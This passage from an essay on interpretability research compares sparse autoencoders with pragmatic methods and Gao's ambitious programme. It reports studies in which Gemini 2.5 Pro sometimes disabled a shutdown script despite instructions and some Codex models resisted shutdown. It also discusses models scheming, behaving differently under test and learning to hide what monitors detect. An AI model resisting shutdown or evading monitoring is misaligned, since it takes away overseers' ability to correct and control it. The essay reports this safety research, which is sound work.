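- SAEs and related methods leave a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing. Larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones had left over, so the error is not just noise.
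- When a researcher switches off one part of a model, later parts often compensate. This is called self-repair, and it makes the part look less important than it was.

DeepMind's team partly shares Hendrycks's picture of a language model. The team suspects that a model contains some clear structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect how well it performs. Hendrycks took the messy rules as a reason to doubt the whole enterprise, but the team thought that the clear structure had already proved useful and that safety work could proceed without understanding the rest.

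The team's new method begins with a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Researchers then choose a proxy task that tracks this goal and that they can measure on today's models. They try the simplest methods first and develop a complicated one only if those fail. In exploratory projects, they can follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether the work has led to anything testable.

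SAEs were the team's main example of what happens without such a task. For much of 2024, the team had measured progress by how accurately an SAE of a given sparsity reconstructed activations. It could not tell what a smaller error meant for what SAEs could do, and it concluded that it had learned little about the central question in the first six months. It learned more when it tried to use SAEs for something. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) distinguished between unknown and known concepts much as Peng and colleagues had.

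An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the simplest-first rule. The model had a series of maths problems to solve and would be shut down before it could finish unless it disabled the shutdown script. It sometimes disabled the script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, it always complied. They did not need an SAE or any other access to the model's activations.

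Simple methods suited that case because the model wrote down its confusion and researchers could test the explanation by changing the wording. A model that hid its reasons would be harder to explain this way. The clearer instruction also did not always work. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite it.

The team still considered SAEs a standard tool for discovery, and said it remained excited about research that used them on a suitable proxy task, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming. It also did not want all ambitious work to stop. Its list of objections included whether it was just giving up, and it answered that in a strict sense it was giving up on complete reverse engineering, but not on making AI safe.

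### Objections to the pragmatic approach

The longest objection in the comments came from someone who doubted that researchers could choose important scientific work by asking how it would have an impact within ten years. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before they had developed them. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that several modest safety methods could together prevent a catastrophe. The two disagreed about whether AI safety needs a deep theory of intelligence, which results about SAEs cannot settle.

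DeepMind's team had conceded part of the objection, agreeing that some of the field should follow pure curiosity, but thought too many researchers already did. It also described a disagreement with Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic had produced the team's favourite example of the pragmatic approach. Lindsey found measurable tasks useful for checking a finding at the end but not for guiding the search. His group had started by wondering what would happen if they steered Sonnet 4.5 towards treating its situation as real use, so the best-known success of the pragmatic approach began as open-ended exploration. DeepMind's team attributed that success to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers do not have.

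Another commenter questioned using today's models as stand-ins for future ones. Starting a model's answer for it, for instance with "My secret plan is", can reveal hidden information now, but a more capable model might detect this. Tests on current models would then overstate how well simple methods will work later, so the commenter preferred models trained to resemble future ones. Nanda's team worried that such models have quirks of their own, though it accepted them for testing a specific prediction.

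*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the appeal of the position but calls it "quietly broken". It lists SAEs, activation oracles, probes and steering vectors as pragmatic tools, so it criticizes how pragmatists judge success, not a particular method.

### Gao's defence of the ambitious goal

Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* on 5 December 2025, days after DeepMind's post. Gao had led OpenAI's 2024 work applying TopK SAEs to GPT-4, but he defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks rather than SAEs in particular, and his main example was a different method.

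He gave two reasons for wanting full understanding. First, when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming, looking at the mechanism may be the only way to tell which is right. He compared this to using a debugger, which shows a program's state directly, instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. Second, future AI may differ greatly from today's models, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

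DeepMind's team had argued that ambitious work lacks good feedback. Gao disagreed and described two tests that could provide it. In one, researchers replace a model's real activations with activations predicted from their written explanations and check whether the model still performs well. In the other, they alter everything their account of a circuit treats as irrelevant and make the same check. Gao wrote that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests. He saw this as room for progress, though it also shows how far the field is from its goal.

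His evidence of progress came from circuit sparsity, in which researchers train a new language model with most of its connections removed. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model works out who received something in a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

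Gao acknowledged that the results were not fully comparable, because his team built models to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers had explained an existing one. Parts of the new models outside the chosen circuits were much less readable, and the approach cannot scale to the most advanced systems. Gao hoped for a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, from 2018, because recurring patterns in such a model might help researchers understand larger ones. He also considered parameter decomposition and Anthropic's circuit tracing promising.

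A commenter raised an objection similar to Hendrycks's argument about length, saying that a model contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, the commenter argued, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter asked what made Gao's programme ambitious instead of pragmatic if he would settle for a good but incomplete answer, but still liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue.

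Another commenter argued for ambition on grounds that Gao had not given: training a model against a signal from a simple tool rewards the model for hiding whatever the tool detects, while a deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause. The failure of the penalties to prevent emergent misalignment gives this some support, but it does not show that full understanding would have worked better, because nobody has it.

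### Potts on the field's two swings

Potts had objected to the enthusiasm for SAEs since at least August 2024, when he wrote on Twitter that they had no record of successes to justify neglecting other methods. DeepMind's team thanked him in its December 2025 post as one of the people who had made some of its points earlier. In informal comments in mid-2026, he criticised both how the field had taken up SAEs and how it had dropped them.

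According to Potts, people treated SAEs as almost the whole of interpretability from 23 May 2024, around the time of Anthropic's Golden Gate demonstration, until DeepMind's post of 26 March 2025. Anthropic had not compared its steering with a simple prompt. He thought a field with so little evidence should have spread its effort over several methods.

He also considered SAEs too expensive for the open-ended discovery that their supporters wanted. To estimate what it would cost to train Gemma Scope again, he started from DeepMind's statement that the project had used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute:

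1. GPT-3 took about $3.14\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of that is about $6.3\times10^{22}$.
2. A suitable chip running at half its maximum speed performs about $10^{14}$ operations per second, so the work takes $6.3\times10^{8}$ chip-seconds, or 175,000 chip-hours.
3. At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, the bill is $210,000 to $350,000.

The real cost could be considerably higher than the estimate, which leaves out running Gemma to produce the activations and storing about 20 pebibytes of them. Potts also thought he might have assumed too high a speed, because DeepMind probably used more precise and therefore slower arithmetic. But the main release contained more than 400 SAEs, so the training estimate averages less than $900 for each, and DeepMind paid it once for everyone who downloads them. Potts is right that a linear probe costs far less, but researchers who use Gemma Scope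 do not have to pay $210,000 for its SAEs.

His main complaint was that most negative evaluations of SAEs had little influence until respected insiders began to criticise the method, and that opinion then changed abruptly and irrationally. He compared this to learning that a jigsaw is only good for cutting curves and concluding that carpentry is useless. He also thought that DeepMind's December post had pushed SAEs further into decline and made people he knew doubt interpretability as a whole. In his view, the team had given the huge task of reverse engineering only about four years.

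The dates make the first part of this hard to test. AxBench appeared in January 2025 and the 113-dataset study in February, so readers had only weeks to react before DeepMind's post cited both. A change of opinion in April could have come from any of the three. The 113-dataset study is also a poor example of evidence from outside DeepMind, because Nanda was its senior author. AxBench is a better example, and DeepMind's team plainly gave it weight. Separating the effects would require something like a monthly count of new SAE projects, adjusted for the months it takes to write a paper, and no such count is known.

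It may also have been reasonable to pay more attention to insiders. DeepMind's team had spent much of a year on SAEs, had good reason to want them to succeed, and knew about attempts that had failed inside the company, so someone who had already read AxBench could still learn something from the team's decision. The decision did not justify a verdict on interpretability in general, but the newsletter version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay shows how easily readers could treat it as one.

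Potts has his own stake in the dispute, since he co-authored AxBench and develops rival methods that look for concepts by intervening in a model's activations. He may also exaggerate how completely people abandoned SAEs. He wrote that Anthropic seemed to drop them for transcoders in March 2025, but Anthropic still used an SAE in its safety tests in 2026.
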